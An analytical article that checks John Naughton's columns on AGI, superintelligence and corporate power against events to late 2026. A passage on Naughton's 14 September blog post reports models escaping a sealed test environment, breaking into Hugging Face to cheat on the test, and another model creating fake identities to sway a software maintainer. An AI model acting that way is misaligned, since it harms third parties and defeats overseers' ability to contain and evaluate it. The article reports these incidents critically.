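# John Naughton's Observer columns on artificial general intelligence and AI doom, checked against events

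## Who John Naughton is and how his claims can be checked

John Naughton (born 1946) is an Irish academic and journalist who writes the technology column in the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper. Since 2015 he has written repeatedly about artificial intelligence. He thinks that machines as capable as people are a distant prospect, and that talk of a machine takeover draws attention away from the companies that own the technology. He has also treated ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, as a useful tool supported by an investment bubble. Much of this is prediction, and by December 2026 a good deal of it could be checked against events.

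Naughton started out as an electrical engineer. In 1972 he joined the Open University, Britain's distance-learning university, as a lecturer in systems. He retired in 2011 and is now its emeritus professor of the public understanding of technology. He is also a senior research fellow at CRASSH, Cambridge University's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities. On his website he says that he co-directed projects there on conspiracy and democracy and on technology and democracy, co-founded the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy in 2020, and chairs its advisory committee. On 27 November 2026 he wrote on his blog that "until recently" he had run a Wolfson College programme that brings mid-career journalists to Cambridge.

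*Professor John Naughton*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), describes him as a systems engineer by background and a historian of the internet. Machine learning is not his research field, but he is familiar with the industry. He invests in technology start-ups, and in March 2026 he told readers of his blog that he had paid almost from the start for Claude, the chatbot made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

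His first regular job at the Observer was as its television critic, from 1987 to mid-1995. By July 2000 he was writing a column about the internet. *Sex and drugs and serious thought* (2000), a Times Higher Education review of his history of the internet, describes the column as alternating between wonder at the new medium and scorn for people who tried to exploit or control it. That description still fits the column fairly well. It is called The Networker and was still running on 30 November 2026.

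Naughton began his blog in 1997 as a private notebook and later opened it to the public, according to a University of Cambridge profile from January 2013. He calls it Memex 1.1, after the memex, a document-linking device that the American scientist Vannevar Bush imagined in 1945.

Naughton's blog now matters more for checking his record, because the Guardian's owners sold the Observer in 2025 to Tortoise Media, a young British news company. His columns then vanished from the web, and some readers suspected foul play. In *Catching up…*, Naughton (2025) reassured them that Tortoise had accidentally overlooked the tags on his column while building a new website in a hurry. He then posted the openings of two of the missing pieces. The archive remained split after that error was fixed. Press Gazette (2025) reported that the Guardian still owns the old Observer archive, that Tortoise may use only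 a limited number of articles from it, and that the new site has had a paywall since November 2025. By August 2026 Naughton was posting whole columns on the blog.

### Engelbart and the computer as a tool

Bush's memex also set off the career of Douglas Engelbart, the man Naughton most admires in computing. In 1945 Engelbart was a US Navy radar technician in the Philippines, waiting for a ship home, when he came across Bush's article in a copy of *Life* in a Red Cross library. Naughton (2013) recounts how the idea stayed with him through five years of wind-tunnel research, until he quit a promising job to work on using computers to extend what people can do. He took a doctorate at Berkeley, joined the Stanford Research Institute in 1957 and set up the Augmentation Research Center there.

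Engelbart called the whole project *augmentation*. In the report on its first phase, he set out to develop "means to augment the human intellect" (Engelbart, 1962). He saw these as extensions of what people had always used to apply their senses, minds and hands, and he treated the person and the tools as a single system to improve. The laboratory then built what he had described. In San Francisco in 1968, he showed a large audience how to handle structured documents with a mouse and a special keypad, and how people in different places could work on the same document at once.

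Most computer scientists of the 1960s put their hopes in thinking machines instead. The journalist John Markoff, in a passage quoted in List Apart's *Douglas Engelbart and the Means to an End*, calls augmentation "in many ways the polar opposite" of artificial intelligence, which aimed to replace people. Naughton sides with Engelbart. He called himself an "acolyte" of Engelbart in *When I Say "Bruno Latour" I Don't Mean "Banana Till"*, a 2015 essay for the website Edge, and he has not changed his view since. On his blog on 16 March 2026, he welcomed a forthcoming book that, according to its publisher, argues for systems that extend human judgement rather than autonomous superintelligent ones, and wrote that he was "in favour of all those things".

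Someone who starts from Engelbart will care much more about what a person can do with a new machine than about whether it could work without the person. That helps to explain why Naughton compares ChatGPT with the spreadsheet program Excel, and why he judges chatbots by trying them on his own work. It also leads to the question of who owns the tools, because the owner usually decides what they are for and what users must give up to have them. Engelbart worked largely on public money, from the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency ARPA, while the tools Naughton writes about come from a few very large companies. In the 2013 profile Naughton complained that people on social networks did not understand the bargain they had made, in which they were the product. When the Economist asked how to control the tech giants, Naughton (2018), in *The 'techlash' goes mainstream*, asked only "what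 took them so long". His later comparison of corporations with superintelligent machines comes from the same concern about ownership.

This starting point, a tool in someone's hand, fits AI agents badly. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks of many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. A mouse does nothing until someone moves it, but an agent can work for hours with nobody watching. People who worry about losing control of AI mostly have agents in mind.

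### The terms

Machine learning is programming by fitting a model to data instead of writing out rules. To filter spam this way, a programmer gives the computer many thousands of messages already marked as spam or not, rather than a list of suspicious words, and the computer adjusts its model until it sorts the messages well. A large language model is a machine-learning system trained to predict text. ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models.

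Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine able to do roughly the full range of mental work that a person can. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Existential risk from AI, which newspapers tend to call "AI doom", is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about this risk, so evidence about the timing does not settle how great the danger is.

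Naughton recognises that arguments about AGI also depend on how it is defined. In April 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen said of o3, then OpenAI's newest model, "I think it is AGI, seriously." Naughton put questions to o3 and found it quicker and slicker than its rivals. In his column of 24 April he concluded that it was not AGI, unless one accepted OpenAI's "ultra-narrow" definition, under which a system qualifies if it can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". He did not need to make that exception, because no model came close to outperforming people at most paid work in April 2025, so o3 failed to meet OpenAI's definition as well as the broader one.

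### How to grade a column

Newspaper columns are hard to assess because they are short, written to entertain and edited by other people. Only the text should count, since editors usually write the headline and the summary line beneath it. The summary line of the o3 column states that AI becomes "truly smart" only by interacting with its environment, and it wrongly expands AGI as "artificial generative intelligence". Naughton gets the term right in the text. A reader who saw only the headline of his 6 March 2026 column, *Make AI more like a human? It's far too clever for that*, might take him for an enthusiast. But he opens the column, as excerpted on his blog on 23 March 2026, by mocking Silicon Valley's promises that AI will cure cancer and make work optional.

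Naughton should be judged on the opinions he asserts or endorses, not on every opinion he passes on. In *Magical thinking and AI*, he mentions the belief that the first superintelligent machine will finish us off or keep us as pets, but that belief belongs to the pessimists he is criticising. His own claim is that the less people know about AI, the stronger their convictions about it seem to be. On 4 December 2026 he quoted a passage arguing that people must learn both to trust and to question their AI tools, and added "Yep", which makes the view his too. Two days earlier he had quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who felt that the week's run of AI proofs in mathematics was how he had always imagined the start of a "singularity", a runaway acceleration of machine intelligence. Naughton wrote that the remarks had made him "sit up", which shows interest but should not be graded as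 agreement.

Columnists seldom make forecasts with dates, which are easy to check. In a column about drones, reprinted on his blog on 23 September 2026, Naughton wrote that armies would "eventually" build drones into their doctrine and training but that "it'll take a while", and he drew a parallel with companies adopting AI. He also says that companies and governments have been relatively slow to adopt AI, which can be checked now. The forecast about armies can't be proved wrong, because "eventually" sets no deadline. Phrases such as "a long way off" also give no date, but they rule out a quick arrival, so the forecast is wrong if the thing arrives within a few years. If it hasn't arrived, the question stays open.

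Some of Naughton's claims are value judgements, which no event could confirm or refute. In his November 2026 column on people who sneer at others for using AI, for example, he called the sneering "manifestly unfair". A few lines later he made a forecast that surveys could eventually test, that shaming would not reduce the use of AI and would only drive it underground. Value judgements therefore get no verdict, though any facts they rest on can. Every other claim gets one of five verdicts.

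| Verdict | What earns it |
|---|---|
| Borne out | Events up to December 2026 match the claim as a reader would have understood it on the day |
| Partly borne out | One part held and another did not, or the direction was right and the size or timing wrong |
| Failed | Events contradict the claim, or its date passed and the thing had not happened |
| Still open | A clear test exists, but the evidence to settle it is not in yet |
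| Too vague to test | No event that anyone could describe would count against it |

On this scale the remark about conviction and knowledge is too vague to test, since Naughton offers no measure of either.

Dates also need care. The Observer comes out on Sundays, but Naughton dates the o3 column to a Thursday, and the column of 6 March 2026 fell on a Friday, presumably because the website ran them first. He may also blog a column days or weeks after it appeared. Such a gap rarely matters when checking a forecast about decades, but it can matter a great deal when checking a comment on a model released the same week.

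The verdicts show whether a claim turned out true, not whether it was sensible when Naughton made it, since even a well-reasoned forecast can turn out wrong and a careless one can turn out right. Naughton also doesn't attach probabilities to his claims. If a forecaster calls a hundred events "70% likely", we can count whether about seventy of them happened, but we can't do that with a phrase like "a long way off".

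Naughton has given a good reason to be lenient with people who guess at the future of technology. In the 2013 profile he imagined a pollster on the bridge at Mainz in 1473, a couple of decades into printing, asking passers-by whether Gutenberg's invention would power the Reformation and make modern science possible. Nobody could have known. He said the web in 2013 was about as old as printing had been in 1473, and "We have no idea where this stuff is leading." This uncertainty counts against predictions of superintelligence and equally against confident dismissals of them, including his own.

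The verdicts also rest on only a selection of his writing: the Edge essay, the o3 column, *Magical thinking and AI*, the pieces that compare ChatGPT with Excel and corporations with superintelligent machines, and a run of columns from 2026. In February that year he wrote about the trade in signals of what people intend to do, and in March about Silicon Valley's promises. Two columns reprinted on his blog in August deal with AI-written claims clogging employment tribunals and with AI companies pulping books to scan them. The drone column followed in September, and in November he wrote about the tech moguls' courtship of Donald Trump, the shaming of AI users, and the fortunes made when Anthropic sold shares to the public. He has written a column a week since at least 2000, so the full archive must run to more than a thousand pieces, and these grades can't give his overall success rate. Selecting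 for AGI and doom probably also makes him look more hostile to the technology than he is. In April 2026 he wrote a column headed *In polarised times, AI may be the centrist the world needs*, and on 13 April he warned readers of his blog that it would get him into trouble, especially with AI's critics.

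## Superintelligence as a distant prospect

Naughton made his first claim about timing in the 2015 Edge essay, and gave a test for it. He longed to ask his computer whether the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of where states come from just describes network effects taken to an extreme, and to get an answer roughly as good as an average graduate student's. His dictation software had just turned the name of Bruno Latour, a French sociologist, into "Banana till", and he thought such an answer was "still a long way off".

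A decent answer needs some knowledge of both halves of the question. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagines people without a government who pay private agencies to protect them. The strongest agency offers the most valuable protection, so clients drift towards it until it dominates the territory. This looks like a network effect, in which a service becomes more valuable with each new user, as the telephone did. But to become a state, the dominant agency must also stop outsiders from enforcing their own rights, and Nozick argues that it then owes them protection as compensation. That step is a moral argument, which network effects don't support. An average graduate student would probably get the first half and might get the second.

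Language models had reached about this level by March 2023. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI placed the model at about the 54th percentile, close to average, for essay writing on the GRE, an exam many American universities have used to select graduate students.

A reader of Naughton's blog later ran a test very like Nozick's. The reader gave eight chatbots the text of *Muskism*, a 2026 book about Elon Musk by Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff, and asked how Karl Marx would analyse Muskism. Naughton called this a "terrific idea" when he posted the results as *An interesting experiment with LLMs*. Claude's answer reportedly raised the question of whether Muskism was a stable successor to the mass production of Henry Ford's day or a symptom of capitalism in decline. ChatGPT's reportedly shifted the argument from who owns the factories to who owns the means of coordination. Either would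 do as the start of a student essay. However, an AI program wrote the summary of the answers and speculated freely in it about each company's motives, so the summary is only weak evidence of how good the answers were.

Results from 2026 far exceed anything Naughton asked for. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right. In September it scored 97.6% on the revised top tier of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The best score when that tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%. By 20 November, Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859, with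 the help of AI. Sloan (2026) recommended the note announcing the proof that day, in *The human voice*.

Unlike questions in political philosophy, these problems have answers that people can check, but they are also much harder than a question about a famous book of 1974. Naughton's forecast was partly right. His graduate student was not imminent in 2015, but the wait was about eight years, and his remark that the technology was getting better "slowly" soon went out of date.

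In the essay, Naughton also agreed with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had compared AI to a train that "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station", meaning that machines could pass human ability and keep going. "He's right", Naughton wrote. The forecast is too vague to test, because "might not" allows for either outcome. But Naughton's agreement shows that he once took the worry seriously, which is hard to reconcile with what he wrote later.

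### Twenty to fifty years away

By February 2018 Naughton had less patience with talk of superintelligence. In the column he posted as *Managing the future that's already here*, he complained that public debate about AI always turned to superintelligent machines, though these "have been 20 to 50 years away ever since we first started worrying". He called them a "distant prospect" and cited the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said he worried about superintelligence the way he worried about overpopulation on Mars, a view that Naughton said "seems about right to me".

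In that column he defined superintelligent machines as having "human-level general intelligence", which is the definition of AGI. Bostrom's train metaphor makes no sense on this definition, because its point is that machine intelligence won't stop at the human level. The confusion makes the forecast easier to check, because AGI should arrive no later than superintelligence.

His history is roughly right. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The same year the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the century ended. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collects 95 forecasts of this kind, and over a third of them put the arrival of such machines 15 to 25 years after the forecast.

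Surveys give a better idea of what the field as a whole believed. AI Impacts, a research group in California, has repeatedly asked researchers with papers at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It has also asked them how likely the long-run effect of such machines is to be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

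| AI Impacts survey | Researchers who answered | Year by which they gave even odds of such machines | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |

When Naughton wrote, the latest answer was 45 years, within his range. His joke depends on the date receding as fast as we approach it, but in the seven years between the first survey and the third, the expected date moved 14 years earlier. The dates are shaky. Only about a fifth of the researchers invited in 2016 replied, and those asked instead when machines could take over every occupation gave a date 77 years later than the others did, although the two questions sound almost the same. The trend is more informative than any one year in the table, and the last survey came before AI agents were much use.

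Agents have since improved very quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) put it at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon would reach a month of full-time work before the end of 2027. Nobody knows whether the rate will hold, and a 50% success rate would be too low for most jobs.

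Forecasters who follow this work closely now expect AGI very soon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. The update's contributors all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that superintelligence in the proper sense, meaning AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

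Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported that month in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. His forecast deserves some weight because he was already predicting human-level AI for around 2028 on his blog in 2011, when that was an eccentric view. A reader in 2018 could have found a serious researcher who expected it in ten years. Industry enthusiasm deserves less weight. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, declared that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. Ben Thompson disagreed in his newsletter Stratechery, because the model does not keep learning.

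There is also good evidence that AGI has not arrived. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. METR's headline figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, while much of Epoch's work calls for judgement, which may explain why models look so much better on METR's measure than on Epoch's. Plenty of capable people would also fall short of Epoch's standard, but a machine that could do roughly the full range of human mental work ought to meet it on at least one task.

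The February 2018 claim that superintelligence is a "distant prospect" is still unresolved. Almost nine years have passed without AGI, so Naughton did not miss something imminent. But if Legg and the AI Futures Project are right, AGI will arrive about ten years after he made the claim, half the shortest time he mentioned, and the claim will have been wrong. By 2026 Naughton himself was worried, so Ng's joke, which treated worrying itself as silly, has aged worse.

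### Mundane machines, calm experts and alchemy

In his August 2018 column on magical thinking, Naughton attacked Arthur C. Clarke's much-quoted remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. He thought it "pernicious" because once people regard something as magic, they stop asking how it works. He described AI as a "relatively mundane" combination of machine learning and big data.

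This is accurate as a list of ingredients. Two months earlier OpenAI had published the first of its GPT models, which it had trained on several thousand unpublished books. Today's models still come from machine learning and a lot of data, though developers have added much more computing power and further training by trial and error. "Mundane" is a value judgement, so it gets no verdict. But readers would surely have taken it as a hint not to expect too much, and that was bad advice, because the same ingredients led to the proofs and physics calculations of 2026.

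He also described the experts as sanguine, in contrast to excited amateurs. That was fair on timing, given their 45-year forecast, and they were also more hopeful than fearful about the outcome. But in 2016 the median researcher put the chance of something as bad as human extinction at 5%, which is alarmingly high for such an outcome. Just under half wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and by 2022 that share had risen to 69%. The claim is partly borne out for the experts of 2018, but "sanguine" would be a poor description of them now.

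The column's best point came from Ali Rahimi, a machine-learning researcher at Google. In a prize lecture in December 2017, Rahimi told colleagues that their field had become alchemy. He meant that they had found methods largely by trial and error, without knowing why they worked or when they would fail. Some colleagues were offended. Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI research, replied that engineers had often built useful things, such as the steam engine, before anyone had a theory to explain them.

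Both men had reasonable arguments. Developers have since learned to estimate from small trial models how much better a large one will be at predicting text, which no alchemist could have done with gold. They know much less about what the finished model will be able to do or how it does it. The Irish Times' *Not even generative AI's developers fully understand how their models work* (2025) described the pursuit of AGI as "the unfathomable in pursuit of the indefinable". Research on the insides of models broadly supports the word "unfathomable". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude chooses a rhyme before it writes the line leading up to it, but their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

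An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed how much this matters, and Naughton retold it on his blog on Monday 14 September, 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in a sealed environment, with the usual safeguards switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in software they were allowed to use and got onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test instead of solving it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting a model to do what people intend.)

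Events therefore support Rahimi's comparison with alchemy as a description of what developers understand, but it was a poor guide to how far they would get. People doubted the alchemists because they never made any gold, whereas machine learning kept producing results that hardly anyone could explain.

### "Longer than you think"

Naughton made his last and shortest forecast of 2018 in his November column, *We already know what it's like to live under Artificial Intelligences*. He asked how long it would take to create superintelligent machines, answered "longer than you think", and moved on to corporations, the column's main subject.

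This prediction is too vague to test because it gives no date and depends on what each reader expected. Anyone who expected superintelligence by 2020 was wrong, as Naughton said they would be, but anyone who shared the researchers' guess of 2061 may find that it arrives sooner than they thought. Naughton was careful about what it would be like to live with such machines, saying that "nobody really knows", and he could have said the same about when they will arrive.

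### A change of mind about danger

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research laid much of the groundwork for modern AI, changed his mind about timing. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about his fears, and told the New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Naughton had joked about nearly the same range. In *Careful what you wish for*, Naughton (2023) called the departure a "bombshell", but still described AI as mostly machine learning under another name.

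Naughton was slow to credit AI systems with any intelligence. In a column earlier that year, reposted with *An interesting experiment with LLMs*, he wrote that calling language models intelligent required "a pretty impoverished conception of intelligence". Around January 2025 he described AI agents as "quasi-intelligent systems" that could break a vague goal into steps and plan much as a person would. This was a real concession, though he kept quotation marks around "understands". In April he refused to call o3 AGI but did not say when he expected AGI to arrive.

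On 2 March 2026 Naughton's quotation of the day was "Nobody knows anything", one insider's summary of what AI executives, economists and investors know about AI's future. Naughton had said much the same about the web in 2013.

Naughton's view of the danger changed much more clearly. On 26 August he recommended an essay by the historian Timothy Garton Ash, who doubts that even an AI disaster on the scale of Hiroshima would make humanity protect itself. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, also reported that Silicon Valley experts expected an extraordinary take-off within a couple of years, as AI began to train its own successors. Naughton praised the "sombre reasoning" about disaster but did not comment on the predicted timing of the take-off.

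Five days later he recommended an essay by the economics blogger Noah Smith as "the first credible scenario I've seen" for AI as a real existential risk. Smith fears that someone will use AI to make a supervirus, and he puts the chance of AI-enabled bioterrorism bringing down civilisation at about 10%. This was a large change for Naughton, who had once thought Ng's joke was about right, but it had little to do with AGI. In Smith's scenario a person does the harm with a very good tool, and such a tool could be dangerous long before it matched people at everything.

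Naughton went further in his post of 14 September, concluding that companies were close to "building machines that are beyond their control". He based this on the Hugging Face break-in and a British government test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to influence the maintainer of a piece of open-source software. His conclusion repeated what he had conceded to Bostrom in 2015 about losing control, but not what he had conceded about superhuman intelligence. In the same post he insisted that agents are "just artefacts", and he mocked commentators who saw moral agency in the messages the models had left for one another.

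His autumn columns follow the same line. On 2 November, in a column reprinted on the blog page headed *Friday 13 November, 2026*, he described the history of language models as "a series of surprises" in which they proved able to converse, then to write software, and then to hack eerily well. A week later he adopted the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view of them as "cultural technologies", tools for reaching knowledge that other people have accumulated. He also praised an essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi that treats them as something like animated epics rather than as minds in the making. These descriptions may be right, but they leave open when a cultural technology will be able to do most people's jobs, and after three surprises he has reason to be wary of guessing.

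Naughton gives no date for AGI in the columns he posted between 26 October and 9 November. The record examined includes no column from 2024 and only two from 2025, so he may have given one in a column not examined. In this record, he comes closest to reopening the question in his blog post of 2 December 2026, when Scott Aaronson's remark about the singularity made him "sit up".

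## Corporate power as the real danger

Naughton's November 2018 column, *We already know what it's like to live under Artificial Intelligences*, opened with I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine and the fears it has inspired. He then wrote that people have lived under such machines since about 1600: "They're called corporations". He returned to the argument in a December 2021 column on the Reith lectures, an annual BBC series that the computer scientist Stuart Russell devoted that year to living with AI.

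The 2021 version of Naughton's argument has four premises. A corporation has more intelligence than any person, because the combined IQ of its staff far exceeds that of ordinary people and often of governments. It outlasts people by far. Its one overriding objective is to maximise shareholder value. It will pursue this regardless of ethics or of the damage to society, democracy and the planet. Naughton concluded that superintelligent machines already dominate our world, and he named Facebook as one.

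The science-fiction writer Charles Stross had made much the same case in *Dude you broke the Future*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. He said artificial intelligence arrived sometime between 1553 and 1844, because he counted corporations as "very old, very slow" AIs. (In 1844 Britain began to let anyone register a company for a fee, where founders had previously needed a royal charter or an act of parliament.) He compared corporations to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns the solar system's metal into paperclips because its makers gave it no other goal. He said a firm must bring in revenue to survive, whatever it makes, and can replace its staff much as a body replaces cells. On Boing Boing (2017), the novelist Cory Doctorow said that he and the writer Ted Chiang also saw corporations as "slow AIs". He added that billionaires who dread runaway machines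 are projecting their fear of their own businesses onto computers, though this is hard to check.

### Four premises and a memo

The first premise is partly borne out. A company can do a wider range of things than any one person, since no single person could design a modern processor and also build the factory for it. But a group's intelligence is not the sum of its members' IQs. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won a game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves with advice from several strong young players. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) allows for a "collective superintelligence" made of many smaller minds, but only if it vastly outperforms anything that exists today, which excludes Facebook.

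The premise about lifespan is wrong. The law allows a corporation to live for ever, but few last very long, and Naughton's example, Facebook, was 17 years old when he used it. Stross himself told the Leipzig audience that a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and less than 20 by 2017. Such figures usually measure how long a firm stays in the index, so they exaggerate how fast companies die. But *The mortality of companies* (Daepp and colleagues, 2015) followed more than 25,000 listed North American firms and found that about half disappeared within any period of roughly ten years, counting mergers as deaths.

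To show that a corporation has a single goal, Naughton quoted a memo that the Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth wrote on 18 June 2016. Naughton called it an "unambiguous statement" of the company's "overriding objective". According to a Santa Clara University page that reprints the memo's central passage, Bosworth posted it for staff the day after Facebook Live broadcast the shooting death of a man in Chicago. Bosworth wrote that Facebook believed so deeply in connecting people that anything that connected more of them more often was "*de facto* good". He said this justified all the company's work on growth, including its "questionable contact importing practices". He accepted that people might die as a result, perhaps in a terrorist attack planned on Facebook.

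The memo is weaker evidence than Naughton suggested. When it leaked in March 2018, Bosworth said he had not agreed with it even when he wrote it, The Daily Dot reported. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said it was something that he and most people at the company "disagreed with strongly", in a statement printed by The Next Web (2018). Both men had good reason to disown the memo once it was public, and it did not hurt Bosworth's career, since the company named him its next chief technology officer in 2021. But Naughton mentioned neither statement. The goal described in the memo also doesn't fit his argument. Bosworth wanted growth in connections, and he dismissed the idea that anyone was doing it for the stock price with a "(ha!)". Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, so he can ignore other shareholders. The company lost about $10 billion on virtual reality in 2021, and he kept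 spending after investors complained.

The last premise, that corporations disregard harm, has much better evidence. In November 2018, the month of Naughton's first column on the subject, Facebook admitted that it had not done enough to stop people using it to incite violence in Myanmar. A few weeks before his second column, Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave the US Congress internal research in which Facebook staff had warned about harm to teenagers and about a news feed that rewarded outrage. So the premise holds for Facebook over those years, though "regardless" is too strong for companies in general, because they sometimes back down.

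### Slow machines and fast ones

Corporations often back down because their own employees make them. Employees can refuse to do the work, resign or call a journalist, and a paperclip maximiser faces no such check. Someone at Facebook evidently leaked Bosworth's memo to a journalist, and Slashdot's *Facebook Employees In An Uproar Over Executive's Leaked Memo* quoted the New York Times on the anger that followed inside the company. That same spring, thousands of Google employees protested against its work on analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

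Corporations also make decisions at human speed, through meetings and lawyers, which gives courts and regulators some chance of keeping up, even if they take years. Nobody can copy a corporation, either. Google had more money and engineers than Facebook when it launched a rival social network, Google+, in 2011, but it closed the consumer version in 2019 because hardly anyone used it. By contrast, anyone who has a language model's files can run a thousand copies of it if enough computers are available.

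These differences limit what we can learn about superintelligent machines from four centuries of corporations, but they don't make the machines look any safer. If an organisation full of people who can object still does serious damage by chasing a crude measure of success, a machine that chases one faster, with no colleagues to object, should worry us more. Some of the checks on corporations are also weakening as software replaces employees who might leak memos out of conscience. Stross pointed out that firms were automating their internal work and keeping each person only until software could do the job better.

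Russell made a closely related argument in his lectures. He said AI researchers call a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve the objectives they give it. That works in a laboratory, but outside it nobody can state the objectives completely. Even a self-driving car has to trade speed against safety, comfort, the law and politeness towards other drivers. A very capable machine with an incomplete objective will sacrifice whatever its makers left out. Bosworth's memo fits this worry better than it fits Naughton's premise about shareholder value, because it describes a company that treated a number it could measure as the good itself.

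Naughton did not use his comparison with corporations to dismiss the idea of intelligent machines. He ended the 2018 column by asking whether we could build machines that behaved better than corporations do, which matters only if such machines are possible. In February 2018 he had found Andrew Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars about right, but by 2021 he presented it as an example of how the industry derides people like Russell. The analogy is too vague to test, because it would fit almost any powerful institution, including the medieval church.

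### The distraction claim

The distraction claim is that talk of future superintelligence draws attention from present harms and from the firms causing them. Naughton raised it in February 2018, in the column he posted as *Managing the future that's already here*. "If one were a conspiracy theorist", he wrote in the version The Guardian (2018) put online, one might ask whether someone had deliberately orchestrated the obsession with a speculative future. That obsession would divert people from the AI already in use, which a handful of corporations controlled. He attributed the question to a hypothetical conspiracy theorist, so the conspiracy should not count against him. He did assert that public debate "invariably" focused on superintelligence, and he wanted people to ask whether present uses of AI were legal, ethical and good for society.

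He recommended two reports that addressed such questions. One came from AI Now, a research institute at New York University. The other was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which 26 experts had published that week on how criminals and hostile states might exploit the technology. He praised it for addressing present-day AI, although its two lead authors were among the people most likely to be accused of distracting everyone from that subject. One worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran, and the other at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

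His January 2019 column, *Media credulity and AI hype*, also fits badly with the conspiracy, because extinction plays no part in the story he said the technology giants wanted the public to believe. In that story, AI would have its glitches but be good for humanity on balance, nobody could stop it, and the companies took ethics very seriously. He reckoned the story was one part fact, three parts "self-serving corporate cant" and one part fantasy.

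The column drew on *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), a study from Oxford's Reuters Institute of 760 articles about AI in six British news outlets during the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the people quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. These figures bear out Naughton's complaint that the press largely took its agenda from the companies, for Britain that year, though counting who gets quoted doesn't show that reporters accepted what they heard uncritically. The same evidence contradicts his claim of eleven months earlier, because most AI stories were about new products.

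The heads of three leading AI companies did start talking about extinction in May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) quoted the linguist Emily Bender's reply that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias.

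Bender's charge fits only some of the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* also lists Russell and others who wrote the standard textbooks on AI. Of the other signatories, Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google and Yoshua Bengio worked at a university. The Decoder noted that executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had signed, but that nobody had signed for Meta, formerly Facebook. Meta's absence counts against reading the statement as a plot by the technology giants, since Facebook is Naughton's favourite example of one.

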